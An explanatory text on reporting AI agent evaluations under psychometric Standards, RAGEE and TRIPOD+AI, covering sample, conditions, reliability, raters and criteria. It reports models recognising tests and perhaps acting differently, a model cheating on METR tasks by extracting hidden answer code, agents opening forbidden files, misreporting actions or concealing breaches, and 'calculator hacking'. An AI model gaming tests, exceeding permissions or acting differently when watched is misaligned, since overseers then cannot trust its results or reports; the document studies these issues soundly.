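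Standard 1.5 applies when a developer states or implies that using the scores will bring about a specific outcome. Suppose the team advertises that companies will have fewer disputes with suppliers if they choose agents by its score. This promise could be false even if the scores do predict disputes, for example if all the agents a company can afford have nearly the same score, or if suppliers cause most of the disputes. To test the promise, the team could assign suppliers at random to agents chosen with the score and agents chosen without it, and count the disputes. Under the Standards, a developer can also rely on a logical or theoretical argument, provided it gives due weight to contrary findings. Because the standard covers implied claims, a developer that only labelled a chart of game scores "trustworthiness" would still have a claim to justify.

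Under Standard 1.4, a user who adopts a new interpretation of a score has to justify it. AI scores often pass through several organisations before they inform a decision. Researchers might publish the games as a description of play, an AI developer might cite the score in a system card as a sign that its model negotiates fairly, and a company might then let the model negotiate alone. The developer becomes a test user when it makes its claim about negotiation, so it has to support that claim, and the company has to support the further inference that the model can negotiate without supervision.

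How much new evidence a user needs depends on what already exists. If an earlier study followed similar agents in similar deals, a small check on the company's own suppliers might be enough. If the company rewrites the games as purchasing conversations, it can't assume the old evidence still applies. The comment on Standard 1.4 makes this point about tests altered for particular groups of people in ways that change the construct, and the same reasoning applies to altered tests of agents.

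This division of labour can fail because a small company may lack the data and staff for a validation study, and the developer can technically satisfy Standard 1.3 with a sentence that few customers read. But the standard covers interpretations that are "common or likely", so a developer may have to add warnings over time. If sales material starts to quote a research team's game score as proof of honesty, that misuse has become common and the team should warn against it.

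### Describing the sample

Standard 1.8 calls for as much detail about the test takers as is practical and permissible. RAGEE covers the sample in items 7 to 11. Items 5a to 6b of TRIPOD+AI call for the sources and dates of the data, the setting, the rules for including participants, and how well the data represent the population.

In human testing it is usually obvious who the test takers are. An AI study can count models, agents built on those models, or repeated runs of one agent as test takers, and a large number of runs can make it easy to overlook how few models were tested. *CoopEval* covers four social dilemmas and four families of mechanisms but tests only six models. Its thousands of decisions per model provide a good deal of evidence about those six and much less about language models in general.

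The choice of models can change a result. *Safety, or Just Capability?* (2026), an audit of safety benchmarks for agents, expanded its original panel to 41 models from 12 organisations. One correlation between capability and safety results was −0.44 in the original panel and +0.07 among only the models added in 2026. The researchers estimated the change from the original panel to the expanded one at +0.27, with a 95 per cent interval from −0.25 to +0.78, so chance could explain it. A reader given only the first figure, without a list of the models, would have no reason to suspect that it might not hold for newer ones.

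The comment on Standard 1.8 mentions self-selection, attrition and exclusion criteria, all of which have counterparts in AI studies. A developer may let outsiders test only some of its models, a provider may withdraw a model during the study, and researchers may drop models that don't work with their software. The audit reports exclusions of the last kind. If agents that refuse to play are also unusually cautious at work, leaving them out without saying so could distort findings about how cautiously agents behave.

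### Describing the conditions

Under Standard 1.10, researchers should describe how they collected their data in enough detail for readers to judge whether the results apply to their own circumstances. The comment on the standard lists conditions that might matter, including the test takers' motivation and preparation, the time allowed, the mode of administration and the training of examiners. Items 19 to 25 of RAGEE cover how assessors gave the risk assessment. These conditions have fairly close counterparts in an AI test, although some take a different form.

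**Model version.** A product name is often too vague, because a provider can change the model behind it. *Safety, or Just Capability?* discloses that it reached models through OpenRouter, which passes requests to various providers, and that it fixed neither the route nor the provider's version. Someone who repeats the requests later may therefore reach a different system. The dates of testing are more important when researchers can't fix the version.

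The system prompt, which contains the standing instructions a model receives before its task, largely takes the place of motivation. What the agent learns about the other player can matter too. *Do LLMs Take Care of Their Own?* (2026) reports that signals of similarity can induce cooperation. In one version of its prompt, each agent learns that both players have completed a named benchmark and sees the percentage by which the other agent's decision-making resembles its own. A report that said only that two agents played the Prisoner's Dilemma would omit what the experiment varied. Researchers should publish the full prompt, including its language and any personality assigned to the agent. *Understanding LLM Agent Behaviours via Game Theory* (2025) describes FAIRGAME, a framework for comparing play across languages and personalities.

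The report should state which tools the agent had and how much of the history it could read. An agent with a calculator can work out payoffs that another agent would get wrong, and an agent that can search old emails may find a promise that another can no longer see. *The Memory Curse*, subtitled "How Expanded Recall Erodes Cooperative Intent", suggests that an agent may cooperate less if a company gives it a longer record than it had in the test.

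An AI evaluation report should state the number of runs and the temperature, a setting that controls how random a model's output is. At temperature zero, a model given the same prompt will usually repeat itself, so 100 runs may contain little more information than one. If the test is a repeated game, the report should also distinguish rounds from matches. One match of 100 rounds and 100 matches of one round both produce 100 choices, but in the long match an early defection can set off retaliation that lasts until the end. Any error bars therefore depend on which design the team used.

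**Partners.** The tit-for-tat agent that cooperated in 1 round out of 100 against a constant defector would, with the same strategy, cooperate in all 100 against a copy of itself. In *The Memory Curse*, all the players in a game run on the same model. The results therefore show how a model treats copies of itself, which a company needs to know if its suppliers use different agents or human negotiators.

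**Choice of tasks.** Researchers should say where the games came from, who selected them and whether they dropped any after seeing results. If the team had removed every game in which all the agents cooperated, the average score would have fallen even though no agent had changed. Researchers should also say whether developers could practise. The Concordia contest gave participants public scenarios and feedback during a development phase, then scored their agents on scenarios the organisers had held back. Under item 16 of TRIPOD+AI, authors should similarly identify differences between the data used to develop a model and the data used to evaluate it.

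**Unusable replies.** Item 7 of TRIPOD+AI covers data preparation and quality checks. Suppose an agent cooperates in 70 of 100 rounds, defects in 20, and in the other 10 gives an answer that the scoring program can't parse. The cooperation rate is 70 per cent if the team keeps those 10 rounds in the total and 78 per cent if it drops them. Both choices are defensible, but readers need to know which one the team made.

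Outside evaluators may be unable to supply some of this, because a provider might add hidden instructions to every conversation or refuse to name the exact version. Collins and colleagues ask authors to say so when information is unknown or irrelevant. If evaluators report that the provider would not disclose its hidden instructions, a company will know that its own agent may run under different ones.

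### Evaluation awareness as a condition of testing

A model may also detect that it is being tested, which researchers call evaluation awareness. Under Standard 1.10, authors should point out features of a study that are likely to differ from normal use and could plausibly affect performance. Evaluation awareness therefore belongs in the report if models can tell tests from real work and might behave differently as a result.

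There is good evidence that many models can tell evaluations from real use when asked. Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues (2026), in *EvalDetectBench*, gave 12 models a set of 746 transcripts, 413 from evaluations and 333 from real use. After each transcript, the model answered up to five questions, such as whether the conversation seemed to serve a real task or an assessment. The transcript's score was the share of answers that pointed to an evaluation. The AUROC is the probability that a randomly chosen evaluation transcript scores higher than a randomly chosen real one, with ties counted as half, so guessing gives 0.5. The models' AUROCs ranged from 0.76 to 0.89, and within each of the three families of closed models, the newest did best.

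These figures measure what models notice when asked. Li and colleagues treat them as an upper bound on what a model would notice unasked, but this assumes that models answer honestly, which nobody has tested. The figures also depend on which model wrote the AI's side of the real conversations. All the models found these conversations less test-like when a Claude model had written that side, and in one experiment the choice of writing model explained 11.25 per cent of the variation in scores. A report that gives an awareness figure should therefore say where its real conversations came from.

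Another approach is to count how often a model mentions, without being prompted, that it might be in a test. In *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study*, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body, placed models in simulated work as a research assistant at an AI company, with opportunities to sabotage safety research. They found no confirmed sabotage. A pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5 mentioned possible testing in 12.7 per cent of cases without written reasoning and 17.1 per cent with it. For Claude Sonnet 4.5, the figures were 26.5 and 36.3 per cent.

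Even a simple count like this needs a definition. In the institute's tests, a second model runs the scenario and can go back to an earlier point if the model under test refuses or mentions being tested, so one case can have several branches. Suppose a model mentions testing in two branches but not in the third and last. The case counts as 0 if the researchers score only the last branch, as 1 if they count a mention in any branch, and as two-thirds if they average the branches. Souly and colleagues keep these three measures separate. If a system card gave only "the awareness rate", readers wouldn't know which of the three to compare it with.

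Souly and colleagues also distinguish two causes of test awareness: the task and an unrealistic environment. They ran ordinary coding tasks in their simulation, then showed models pairs of records, one from the simulation and one from the institute's own use of Claude Code, a coding assistant, and asked which was simulated. The best model was right 62 per cent of the time, where guessing would give 50 per cent. But the models still found the sabotage scenarios more test-like than real work. The environment was fairly convincing, and the models probably recognised the test from the tasks.

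Suspicion caused by a task matters less if the agent would meet the same task at work, since it would presumably be just as suspicious there. This reasoning doesn't apply to the 100 games, because a purchasing agent doesn't play the Prisoner's Dilemma at work. The games also contain the kinds of cues listed in *Evaluation Awareness Shifts from Format to Context with Model Scale* (2026), which include rigid formatting and tests that a model remembers from its training text.

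It is less clear whether awareness changes behaviour. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) cites an experiment in which Anthropic altered Claude Sonnet 4.5's internal activity to make it less likely to say that it was being tested. In some cases the model then became more likely to misbehave in scenarios designed to tempt it. By contrast, *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* (2026) cites work by Knecht and colleagues, who found that reasoning models' statements that they were being tested had little effect on the models' behaviour. Both findings can be true, since the models and methods differ. Evaluators don't have to settle the question before making a disclosure under Standard 1.10, because the standard requires only that an effect be plausible.

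Awareness of being tested could also shift the results in either direction. A model that suspects its character is being tested may cooperate more than it would in ordinary use. If it takes the game for a mathematics exercise, it may defect because textbooks give defection as the solution. Authors therefore shouldn't assume that awareness always makes a model look better.

According to *A Model Organism for Studying Unverbalized Evaluation Awareness* (2026), system cards typically measure evaluation awareness by having a language model search the tested model's reasoning for spontaneous mentions of being tested. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) reports that a simple classifier could separate test prompts from ordinary ones in all six models studied, using only the model's internal activity, with an AUROC above 0.7 at the best layer. A model can therefore carry this information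 without mentioning it, so searching its reasoning can miss a good deal, though the result doesn't show that the model acts on the information. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026), a study of 37 open models, argues that safety claims can mislead unless they specify which kind of awareness the researchers measured.

Li and colleagues want evaluators to publish awareness scores beside benchmark results. An evaluator may also decide that a result can't support any conclusion. *A Calibrated Instrument* describes an outside evaluator that declined to issue an assessment of a model's alignment because the model seemed to recognise the test.

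The team could report the cooperation score separately for matches in which the agent mentions testing and matches in which it doesn't. Suppose the agent plays 100 one-round matches and mentions a possible test in 20 of them. It cooperates in 18 of those 20 (90 per cent) and in 52 of the other 80 (65 per cent), for an overall rate of 70 per cent. The company can't assume that the agent will cooperate 65 per cent of the time at work, because the agent may have recognised the test without saying so in some of the 80 matches, and whatever prompted its remarks in the other 20, such as an oddly worded offer, may also have affected its choices. The team would learn more from an experiment in which the agent faces the same offers with and without the cues that reveal the test.

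## Reporting how consistent scores and raters are

An agent that cooperates in 70 of 100 episodes today may cooperate in 64 or 77 tomorrow, even if the model, prompt and games stay the same. Standard 2.0, the guiding principle of the reliability chapter, calls for evidence of how consistent scores are for each intended use. How much consistency a user needs depends on the decision. A rough score may be good enough for choosing agents for a supervised trial, but not for deciding which agent signs contracts without review.

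The Standards reject bare statements that a test is "reliable" or that its reliability is 0.90. Under Standard 2.19, authors should describe the method and sample used to obtain the figure. For the cooperation test, an adequate sentence might be: "Forty agents built on 12 models played two different sets of 50 games a day apart, and their scores on the two sets correlated at 0.90." Readers can then see that the figure reflects changes of game and day, but not changes in how the instructions are worded.

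### What counts as repeating the test

Before researchers can measure consistency, they have to decide what may change between repetitions of a test. Standard 2.1 calls for a clear statement of this range of changes, with reasons, and under Standard 2.2 the evidence should match both the range and the intended interpretation. In an AI test, the main things that can vary are the randomness in the model's output, the prompt's wording, the choice of tasks and the judge who scores the results.

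Each of these needs a different kind of repetition. The team can run the same prompt again, rewrite the instructions while keeping the payoffs, draw new games from the same specification, or have another judge score the same transcripts. Standard 2.6 warns against treating the resulting figures as interchangeable. For example, an agent at temperature zero might get the same score on every run and still lose 20 points when the team replaces "partner" with "opponent" in the instructions.

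Whether such a change of wording counts as error depends on the claim. In survey research, substantially rewording a test usually makes it a different test. By the same reasoning, an AI evaluator whose claim concerns one prompt could reasonably report only repeated runs of that prompt. But a company will write its own instructions for a purchasing agent, so the effect of wording is part of its uncertainty, and the evaluator should measure it.

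Repeating an evaluation reveals only random error. Suppose the scoring program counts "I won't defect" as a defection because it searches for the word "defect". Every run will then score too low, but the scores may still be very consistent. The Standards treat such a fault as a threat to validity, and researchers have to look for it by other means, such as reading a sample of the transcripts.

### The standard error of measurement

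The standard error of measurement is the standard deviation of one test taker's scores over repeated testing. Researchers can seldom test a person often enough to measure it directly, so they estimate an average for a group:

*standard error of measurement = standard deviation of scores in the group × √(1 − reliability coefficient)*

The reliability coefficient is the correlation between scores on two equivalent versions of the test. If the scores of 40 agents have a standard deviation of 12.5 points and the coefficient is 0.84, the standard error of measurement is 12.5 × √(1 − 0.84) = 5 points. An agent that scores 70 then has a 95 per cent interval of about 60 to 80. With AI agents, evaluators can also measure this error more directly by running the whole test 20 times, restarting the agent from the same state each time, and calculating the standard deviation of its scores.

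The standard error is usually more useful to the company than the coefficient, which depends on how much the agents in the sample differ. If the company tests a shortlist of similar agents whose scores have a standard deviation of only 6.25 points, the standard error may still be 5 points, but the coefficient would then fall to 0.36. The test measures each agent as precisely as before, but these agents are too alike for it to rank them well.

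The difference between two agents' scores is less precise than either score alone. Standard 2.4 calls for standard errors of differences when the interpretation rests on a difference. If two agents' errors are independent, the standard error of the difference is √2 × 5, or about 7 points, and the 95 per cent margin is about 14. A chart that shows one agent at 70 and another at 80 therefore isn't good evidence that the second is more cooperative. Standard 2.3 also requires separate estimates of precision for subscores. If the team reports cooperation with strangers and with regular partners separately, each score uses only some of the games and will probably be less precise than the total.

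When a test has a pass mark, Standard 2.14 calls for the standard error near that mark, and Standard 2.16 for the percentage of test takers who would get the same result twice. Suppose the company accepts agents that score at least 70, and the standard error is 5. An agent whose long-run average is 85 will almost always pass. One whose average is 75 will pass about 84 per cent of the time, and if tested twice, it will get the same result only about 73 per cent of the time. An agent whose average is exactly 70 will pass about half the time. If a report lists which agents passed but leaves out this information, readers can't tell which of them would be likely to pass again.

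### Episodes that share a scenario

Most error bars on AI test scores are based on the number of episodes (complete games or conversations). If an agent cooperates in 70 of 100 independent episodes, the standard error of the rate is √(0.7 × 0.3 ÷ 100) = 0.046, and the 95 per cent interval is about ±9 percentage points.

Episodes are often not independent. Suppose the team wrote 10 scenarios, such as a late delivery or a better offer from a rival, and ran each one 10 times. An agent that honours its agreement in one run of the late-delivery scenario will probably do so in the next, so the second run adds less information than a new scenario would. The within-scenario correlation measures how alike such runs are. If it is 0.3, the variance of the overall rate grows by this factor:

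*1 + (episodes per scenario − 1) × correlation = 1 + 9 × 0.3 = 3.7*

The standard error grows by a factor of √3.7, or about 1.9, so the interval widens to about ±17 points. The 100 episodes hold as much information as 27 independent ones. With so few scenarios, ±17 is still slightly too narrow, because the usual multiplier of 1.96 assumes a large sample. The multiplier suited to 10 scenarios is 2.26, which gives about ±20.

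Adding scenarios would narrow the interval more than adding runs. If the team doubles the runs to 20 per scenario, the interval narrows only from ±17 to ±16 points. If it instead doubles the scenarios to 20 and keeps 10 runs of each, the interval narrows to ±12 with the same total of 200 episodes. Extra runs take less work than new scenarios, so it is tempting to report a large number of episodes and leave the number of scenarios in an appendix.

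The wider interval is right only if the scenarios represent a larger set. If the company cares only about these 10, differences between them are not a source of error, and the interval is about ±7.5 points. The same 70 per cent can therefore have very different margins of error depending on the claim, which is why Standard 2.2 links the evidence to the interpretation.

TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, covers part of this. Item 23a requires confidence intervals for estimates of a model's performance. Items 12d and 23b concern differences in performance between clusters, such as hospitals or countries, though authors need to report these differences only if they examined them. In a cooperation test, scenarios are one kind of cluster, and agents built on the same model form another.

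If other sources of error are independent, their variances can be added in the same way. The runs and scenarios above contribute about 78 squared percentage points. Suppose the choice of wording adds 36 and the choice of judge adds 7. The total is then 121, which gives a standard error of √121 = 11 points, compared with less than 4 if the team had only repeated the same prompts and scenarios with the same judge. An error bar therefore needs a label listing the sources it includes. With separate estimates for each source, the team could also see where more work would reduce the error most, which in this case is on new scenarios and wordings.

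### Agreement between raters

Standard 1.9 applies when validity evidence depends on raters' judgements, such as whether an agent dealt fairly in a conversation about prices. Authors should describe how they chose the raters, the raters' qualifications, training and instructions, whether the raters worked independently, and how far the raters agreed. According to the comment on the standard, authors should also specify whether they measured agreement before or after the raters discussed their answers. This matters because raters who settle every dispute through discussion will agree perfectly even if the scoring rules are unclear.

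The other documents vary in what they require. Items 21 and 35 of RAGEE cover agreement between raters, but authors may omit the figure if they explain why. This is sensible when one clinician interviewed each patient, since nobody can repeat the interview. AI evaluators would rarely have this excuse, because they can keep the transcripts and give them to a second rater. In TRIPOD+AI, items 8b and 9c call for the qualifications and demographic characteristics of people who make subjective judgements about outcomes or predictors, but not for their level of agreement. A report could meet both items by describing two experienced contract lawyers without disclosing that they disagreed about a third of the transcripts. The Principles, which SIOP revised to be consistent with the Standards, also treat reliability as part of the evidence on a selection procedure, including one that relies on interviewers'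 ratings.

The percentage of cases on which raters agree can be misleading when most cases fall into one category. Suppose two raters each call 80 of 100 transcripts cooperative and agree on 86. If they had assigned their labels at random, in the same proportions, both would have said "cooperative" in 0.8 × 0.8 = 64 per cent of cases and "uncooperative" in 0.2 × 0.2 = 4 per cent, so chance alone would produce agreement of 0.68. Cohen's kappa measures how far the raters exceed chance, as a share of the most by which they could exceed it:

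*kappa = (observed agreement − chance agreement) ÷ (1 − chance agreement) = (0.86 − 0.68) ÷ (1 − 0.68) = 0.56*

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, and 0 means the agreement expected by chance. The full counts show why 0.56 is much less impressive than 86 per cent. The raters agreed that 73 transcripts were cooperative and 13 were uncooperative, and they disagreed on the other 14. When one rater found an agent uncooperative, the other agreed only 13 times out of 20. With 100 transcripts, the kappa estimate is also imprecise, with a 95 per cent interval of about 0.36 to 0.77.

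A weakness of kappa is that it depends on how common each category is. If each rater had called 50 transcripts cooperative and they had again agreed on 86, kappa would have been 0.72. If each had called 95 cooperative and they had agreed on 92, it would have been only 0.16, because they would have agreed on just one of the five transcripts that each found uncooperative. This matters for safety tests, where bad conduct is often rare and raters can agree on 92 per cent of episodes while disagreeing almost completely about which ones were bad. Authors can avoid these problems by publishing the table of counts, from which readers can calculate any statistic they like.

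Agreement between raters is also separate from consistency in the agent's behavior, and Standard 2.7 calls for evidence on both. Two raters might give the same verdict on 99 of 100 transcripts while the agent cooperates in every episode of one scenario and almost none of the next. Their agreement would then give no reason to expect a similar score on new scenarios.

### Language models as raters

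Evaluators often use a second language model to score transcripts, because human raters are slow and expensive. Standard 1.9 was written for human experts, but most of it is easy to apply to a model judge. For qualifications, the evaluator can report the judge's name and version and evidence of how well it scores transcripts of this kind. The judge's instructions are the scoring prompt, which the evaluator can publish in full. Readers also need to know whether the judge saw the tested model's private reasoning or only its messages, since the tested model may write a friendly message after planning to break an agreement.

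The independence of AI judges is harder to establish. Ten copies of one model are closer to one rater asked ten times than to a panel of ten, and a judge built on the same model as the agent may overlook the same things the agent does. Agreement among the ten copies is evidence that the judge is consistent with itself, but it can be consistently wrong. Suppose an agent breaks its agreement in 5 of 100 episodes. The judge catches 4 of them but also flags 6 episodes in which the agent bargained hard but honestly. It therefore reports a rate of 10 per cent, twice the true figure, and may do so on every run.

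Evaluators can address this by having people score some of the same transcripts without seeing the judge's verdicts, then reporting how well those people agree with one another and with the judge. If the human raters' kappa is only 0.56, low agreement with the judge may reflect vague scoring rules as much as a poor judge. The sample should include many of the transcripts the judge flagged, because a random sample of 50 from the case above would contain only about two or three real breaches. The evaluator then has to weight the results to correct for this oversampling.

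A company that replaces the judge with a cheaper model can't rely on the original reliability figures. Standard 2.8 calls for separate reliability data when users score answers locally, and a new judge needs separate data too.

### How a scoring rule changed METR's result

Even when raters agree on what an agent did, the score can depend on how the evaluator counts that behaviour. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI models, met this problem when it tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol. METR estimates a model's 50 per cent time horizon, the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes half the time. The test had over 100 coding tasks, which take people from a few minutes to a day, according to Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it*.

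METR detected a higher rate of cheating in Sol than in any other public model it had tested with the same agent software. It defines cheating as exploiting bugs in the test environment or using strategies that the task disallows. In one task, the model extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. METR normally marks such attempts as failures, which gave a time horizon of about 11.3 hours, with a 95 per cent interval of 5 to 40 hours. The estimate rose to over 270 hours when METR counted them as successes, and to 71 hours, with an interval of 13 to 11,400 hours, when it discarded them.

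For example, suppose a model attempts 20 tasks that each take a person a day. It solves 6 honestly, cheats on 8 and fails 6. Its success rate is 30 per cent if cheating counts as failure, 70 per cent if it counts as success, and 50 per cent if the evaluator drops the 8 attempts. The length of task that the model can complete half the time is therefore less than a day under the first rule, more than a day under the second, and about a day under the third.

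A user who wants to know how often the model delivers legitimate work should count cheating as failure. But this rule can underestimate the model's ability, because a model that cheats on a task might have been able to solve it honestly. Counting cheating as success credits the model with work it didn't do. Discarding the cheating attempts removed all the data on several of METR's most informative long tasks, which is why the interval became so wide. The top of Sol's range was then almost 900 times the bottom. For an earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.1-Codex-Max, METR estimated 2 hours 42 minutes with a range of 75 to 350 minutes, so the top was nearly five times the bottom.

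The interval for METR's standard rule contains neither of the other two estimates. It covers uncertainty under that rule but not the choice of rule, so reporting only "11.3 hours (5 to 40)" would have made the result look far more certain than it was. The choice of rule also affects how Sol compares with other models. Transformer points out that 11.3 hours puts Sol roughly level with Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, whereas 270 hours is nearly seven working weeks.

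METR published all three figures and said it considered none of them a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not significantly beyond the state of the art, based on other benchmark scores that OpenAI had shared and on the long-term trend. It also cautioned that prompts and task wording can influence how often a model cheats, so the number of disputed attempts depends on the test conditions. The estimate also depends on how well evaluators detect cheating, because they will probably count any cheating attempt they miss as a success. Whoever decides which attempts were cheating is a rater, so readers need to know how consistent those decisions are.

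Cooperation tests can raise the same difficulty. Suppose that in 15 of 100 simulated negotiations, an agent opens a file it was told not to read and learns the supplier's lowest acceptable price. It still offers a fair deal in 12 of those 15, and in 58 of the other 85. Its cooperation rate is 70 per cent if the team ignores the file, 58 per cent if it counts all 15 negotiations as uncooperative, and 68 per cent if it excludes them. The team should choose a rule before it sees the results and also publish these counts, because a company that cares more about snooping than about prices may want to apply a different rule.

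## Reporting the criterion and the follow-up

Even a perfectly consistent cooperation score is not evidence of how agents will deal with the company's suppliers until someone compares it with what agents later do, and the comparison is only as good as the criterion. A study that counts supplier complaints can show that a score predicts complaints, but it shows much less about broken agreements if some suppliers complain about everything and others never complain.

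The Standards let test users choose the criterion. Under Standard 1.17, authors should report how suitable the criterion is and how well they measured it. The comment on the standard lists the criterion's reliability, how far it represents the intended construct and how far extraneous factors are likely to influence it. Standard 1.16 applies to any other variable that researchers compare with test scores. Authors should explain why they chose the variable and point out anything other than the constructs themselves that could make the two measures agree. For example, if the same AI judge scores both the games and the later negotiations and favours polite agents, polite agents will score well on both. The scores would then correlate even if the games did not predict whether agents keep agreements.

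### What makes a criterion suitable

The Principles use four concepts to judge a criterion, one of which is relevance. A criterion is relevant if it reflects behaviour or results that matter in the job. For a salesperson, the value of orders is relevant, but hours spent at a desk probably aren't, even though an employer can easily record them.

A criterion is deficient if it leaves out something important. Order values, for example, are deficient if customers cancel a third of the orders a month later. A criterion is contaminated if something irrelevant affects it systematically. For example, a salesperson with a rich territory will sell more than an equally good colleague with a poor one. Supervisors' ratings are also contaminated if the supervisors know the test scores and give high scorers the benefit of the doubt.

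The criterion also has to be reliable, and one week's sales may not be, because they may depend mostly on luck. An unreliable criterion limits how well any test can appear to predict it. Suppose two supervisors rate the same salespeople independently and their ratings correlate at 0.5. Even a test that perfectly measured the performance they are both trying to rate would correlate with one supervisor's ratings at only √0.5, or about 0.71.

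A criterion for AI agents can fail in the same ways. The company could count lawsuits over broken agreements. This count would be relevant but very deficient, since few suppliers sue over a late payment. It would also be contaminated, because it would partly reflect whether suppliers can afford lawyers, and small ones often can't.

### Events, sources and time at risk

Items 26 to 30 of RAGEE cover a study's temporal design, the setting of the follow-up, the time at risk, the events that count as violence and the source of information about them. The temporal design matters because researchers sometimes score old case files after the follow-up has ended, and an assessor who knows that a patient later attacked someone may read the file differently. The setting matters because it can leave little opportunity for the behavior being predicted, such as a patient assaulting a stranger while on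 a locked ward, or an agent breaking an agreement when a manager has to approve its every message.

The source of outcome data can change what a study predicts. Suppose researchers follow 100 patients with high risk scores and 100 with low scores for a year. In confidential interviews, 30 of the high scorers and 20 of the low scorers report that they were violent. Police arrest 15 of the 30 but only 2 of the 20, because many high scorers have a criminal record and the police already know them. High scorers are therefore 1.5 times as likely as low scorers to have the outcome if the criterion is self-reported violence, and 7.5 times as likely if it is arrest.

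Both figures are correct, but the larger one reflects the behavior of police as well as patients. A hospital that wants to protect a patient's family needs to know about violence that never reaches the police. Self-reports are incomplete too, because people forget or conceal what they did. If a paper says only that its scores "predict violence", readers can't tell which measure of violence was used.

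Time at risk is the part of the follow-up in which the event could have happened. A patient who spends six months of the year in prison could be violent in the community only during the other six. For purchasing agents, the number of agreements that fall due is a better measure of exposure than the number of days. Suppose one agent has a 1 per cent chance of breaking each agreement and handles 400 of them, while another has a 5 per cent chance and handles 20. The first agent has a 98 per cent chance of at least one breach (1 − 0.99⁴⁰⁰), and the second has a 64 per cent chance (1 − 0.95²⁰). A study that recorded only whether each agent had ever broken an agreement would be more likely to record a failure for the first agent, although the second is five times as likely to break any given agreement.

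TRIPOD+AI, by Collins and colleagues, has similar requirements. Researchers should clearly define the outcome and the time horizon, and explain how and when they assessed the outcome and why they chose it (item 8a). Item 8b covers the qualifications of people who make subjective judgements, which here means whoever decides what counts as a breach. Researchers should also report any steps taken to blind the assessment (item 8c), the date follow-up ended (item 5b), and a summary of the length of follow-up, with the numbers of participants with and without the outcome (item 20a).

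Item 6c covers the treatments that patients received, which matter because a treatment can prevent the event that a model predicted. Similarly, if the company reads the test results and has a manager check every contract that low-scoring agents handle, those agents may break few agreements. The score would then look useless, even though it correctly identified the agents that needed checking.

### A criterion for the cooperation test

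The team with the 100 games could define its criterion like this:

> The outcome is a breach of an explicit agreement. An agreement is explicit if both sides have accepted, in writing, terms specifying who must do what and by when. The agent breaches the agreement if it does not do what the terms require on time, unless the supplier has released it beforehand. We count agreements that fall due within 90 days of the agent's first day at work. Two contract specialists read the deployment logs separately and classify each agreement as kept, breached or unclear. They do not know the agent's test score or which model it runs on.

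The team should also justify the 90-day window, perhaps by noting that most of the company's agreements fall due within 60 days. The window excludes a contract signed on day 80 for delivery on day 150, so the study can't show whether agents keep long-term promises. Hiding the model's name is part of the blinding, because a specialist who knows the published scores could use it to infer the agent's score.

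The results could then read: "We tested 40 agents, and companies deployed 36 of them for the full 90 days. In that time 5,200 agreements fell due. The specialists classified 5,010 as kept, 130 as breached and 60 as unclear." From these counts, readers can work out that the breach rate is 2.5 per cent if none of the unclear cases were breaches and 3.7 per cent if all of them were. They would still need to know why companies didn't deploy the other four agents for the full 90 days. If those four had the lowest scores, the study provides little evidence about agents like them.

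**A breach ordered by the user.** Suppose a manager tells the agent to cancel an order it has already confirmed. The supplier has lost a sale, but the agent's disposition to cooperate may have had nothing to do with it. If the company wants to predict what the agent does when the choice is its own, the team should exclude such agreements and report how many there were. If managers had ordered 40 of the 130 breaches, the rate would fall to 90 in 5,160, or 1.7 per cent. A supplier that wants to know how often to expect broken agreements should count them all. The team also needs a rule for vague instructions such as "cut costs this month", which leave the agent to decide whether to break a promise.

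**An undetected breach.** The logs may show which grade of steel the agent promised but not which grade it shipped. An agent may also report doing something it hasn't done. The team can compare the logs with payment and delivery records, then audit a random sample of agreements that nobody has questioned. Suppose that in a separate set of 1,000 agreements, reviewers find 20 breaches, and a closer audit of 100 of the other 980 finds 3 more. The best estimate is that about 29 of the 980 were breached, for a total of 49, more than twice the original count. Because the audit is small, the 95 per cent interval is wide, from about 6 to 83 hidden breaches.

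If reviewers miss the same share of every agent's breaches, the comparison between agents remains roughly fair. It is less fair if more capable agents are better at hiding their breaches, because a test that partly measures capability would then seem to predict honest behavior.

**A model updated midway.** If the provider replaces the model behind 12 of the 36 agents on day 40 of a 90-day follow-up, the team has 2,640 agent-days of data on the versions it tested, instead of 3,240. For a claim about a particular model, the team could end the follow-up of those 12 agents on day 40, as a medical study does when a patient moves away. If the company is buying a service that includes updates, it may care about all 90 days, and the team can report both results. Agreements made by the old version and broken by the new one need a separate count, because neither version is clearly responsible.

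### What AI studies have used as a criterion

Much of the available evidence compares one test with another. *Cooperative Profiles* scored 41 models on economic games and used team performance on scientific tasks as its criterion. Researchers can collect such criteria quickly and control the conditions. But when both measures are tests, their results may agree because of features the tests share, such as requiring a model to follow formatting instructions. A model may also recognise both as evaluations.

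Researchers at OpenAI have gone further by checking forecasts against how models behaved after release. In December 2025 they described "production evaluations" on the company's alignment blog. In a later paper, *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues took real ChatGPT conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. An AI grader then checked the replies for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as lying about tool use. The share of replies with each kind was the forecast, and the criterion was the corresponding share in real conversations with the new model 7 to 21 days after its release.

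The main forecasts, for GPT-5.4, illustrate why RAGEE has an item on temporal design. Williams and colleagues registered their first forecasts before the model's release in March 2026, but improved their method afterwards and registered new ones on 20 April. Nobody on the team looked at the real results until the next day. The forecasts were therefore blind to the outcome, but the team made the revised ones after the events they predicted. The team later corrected errors in the figures used for comparison.

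Some forecasts were very accurate. Under the previous model, the rate of lying about tools was 65 per 100,000 replies. The simulation predicted 198 for GPT-5.4, and the real rate was 207. Across three releases, the method also correctly predicted the direction of change in 12 of 13 cases where a type of disallowed content became at least 1.5 times more or less common. OpenAI's existing tests, which use prompts chosen for having caused problems before, predicted 7 of the 13 correctly.

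The method did less well against a simple baseline, which assumed that each rate would stay the same as under the previous model. Its forecasts were closer than the baseline's in 11 of the 20 categories but no better on average. Its worst miss was on "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator while behaving as if it had searched for something. The forecast was 1.7 per 100,000 replies, and the actual rate was 35.2.

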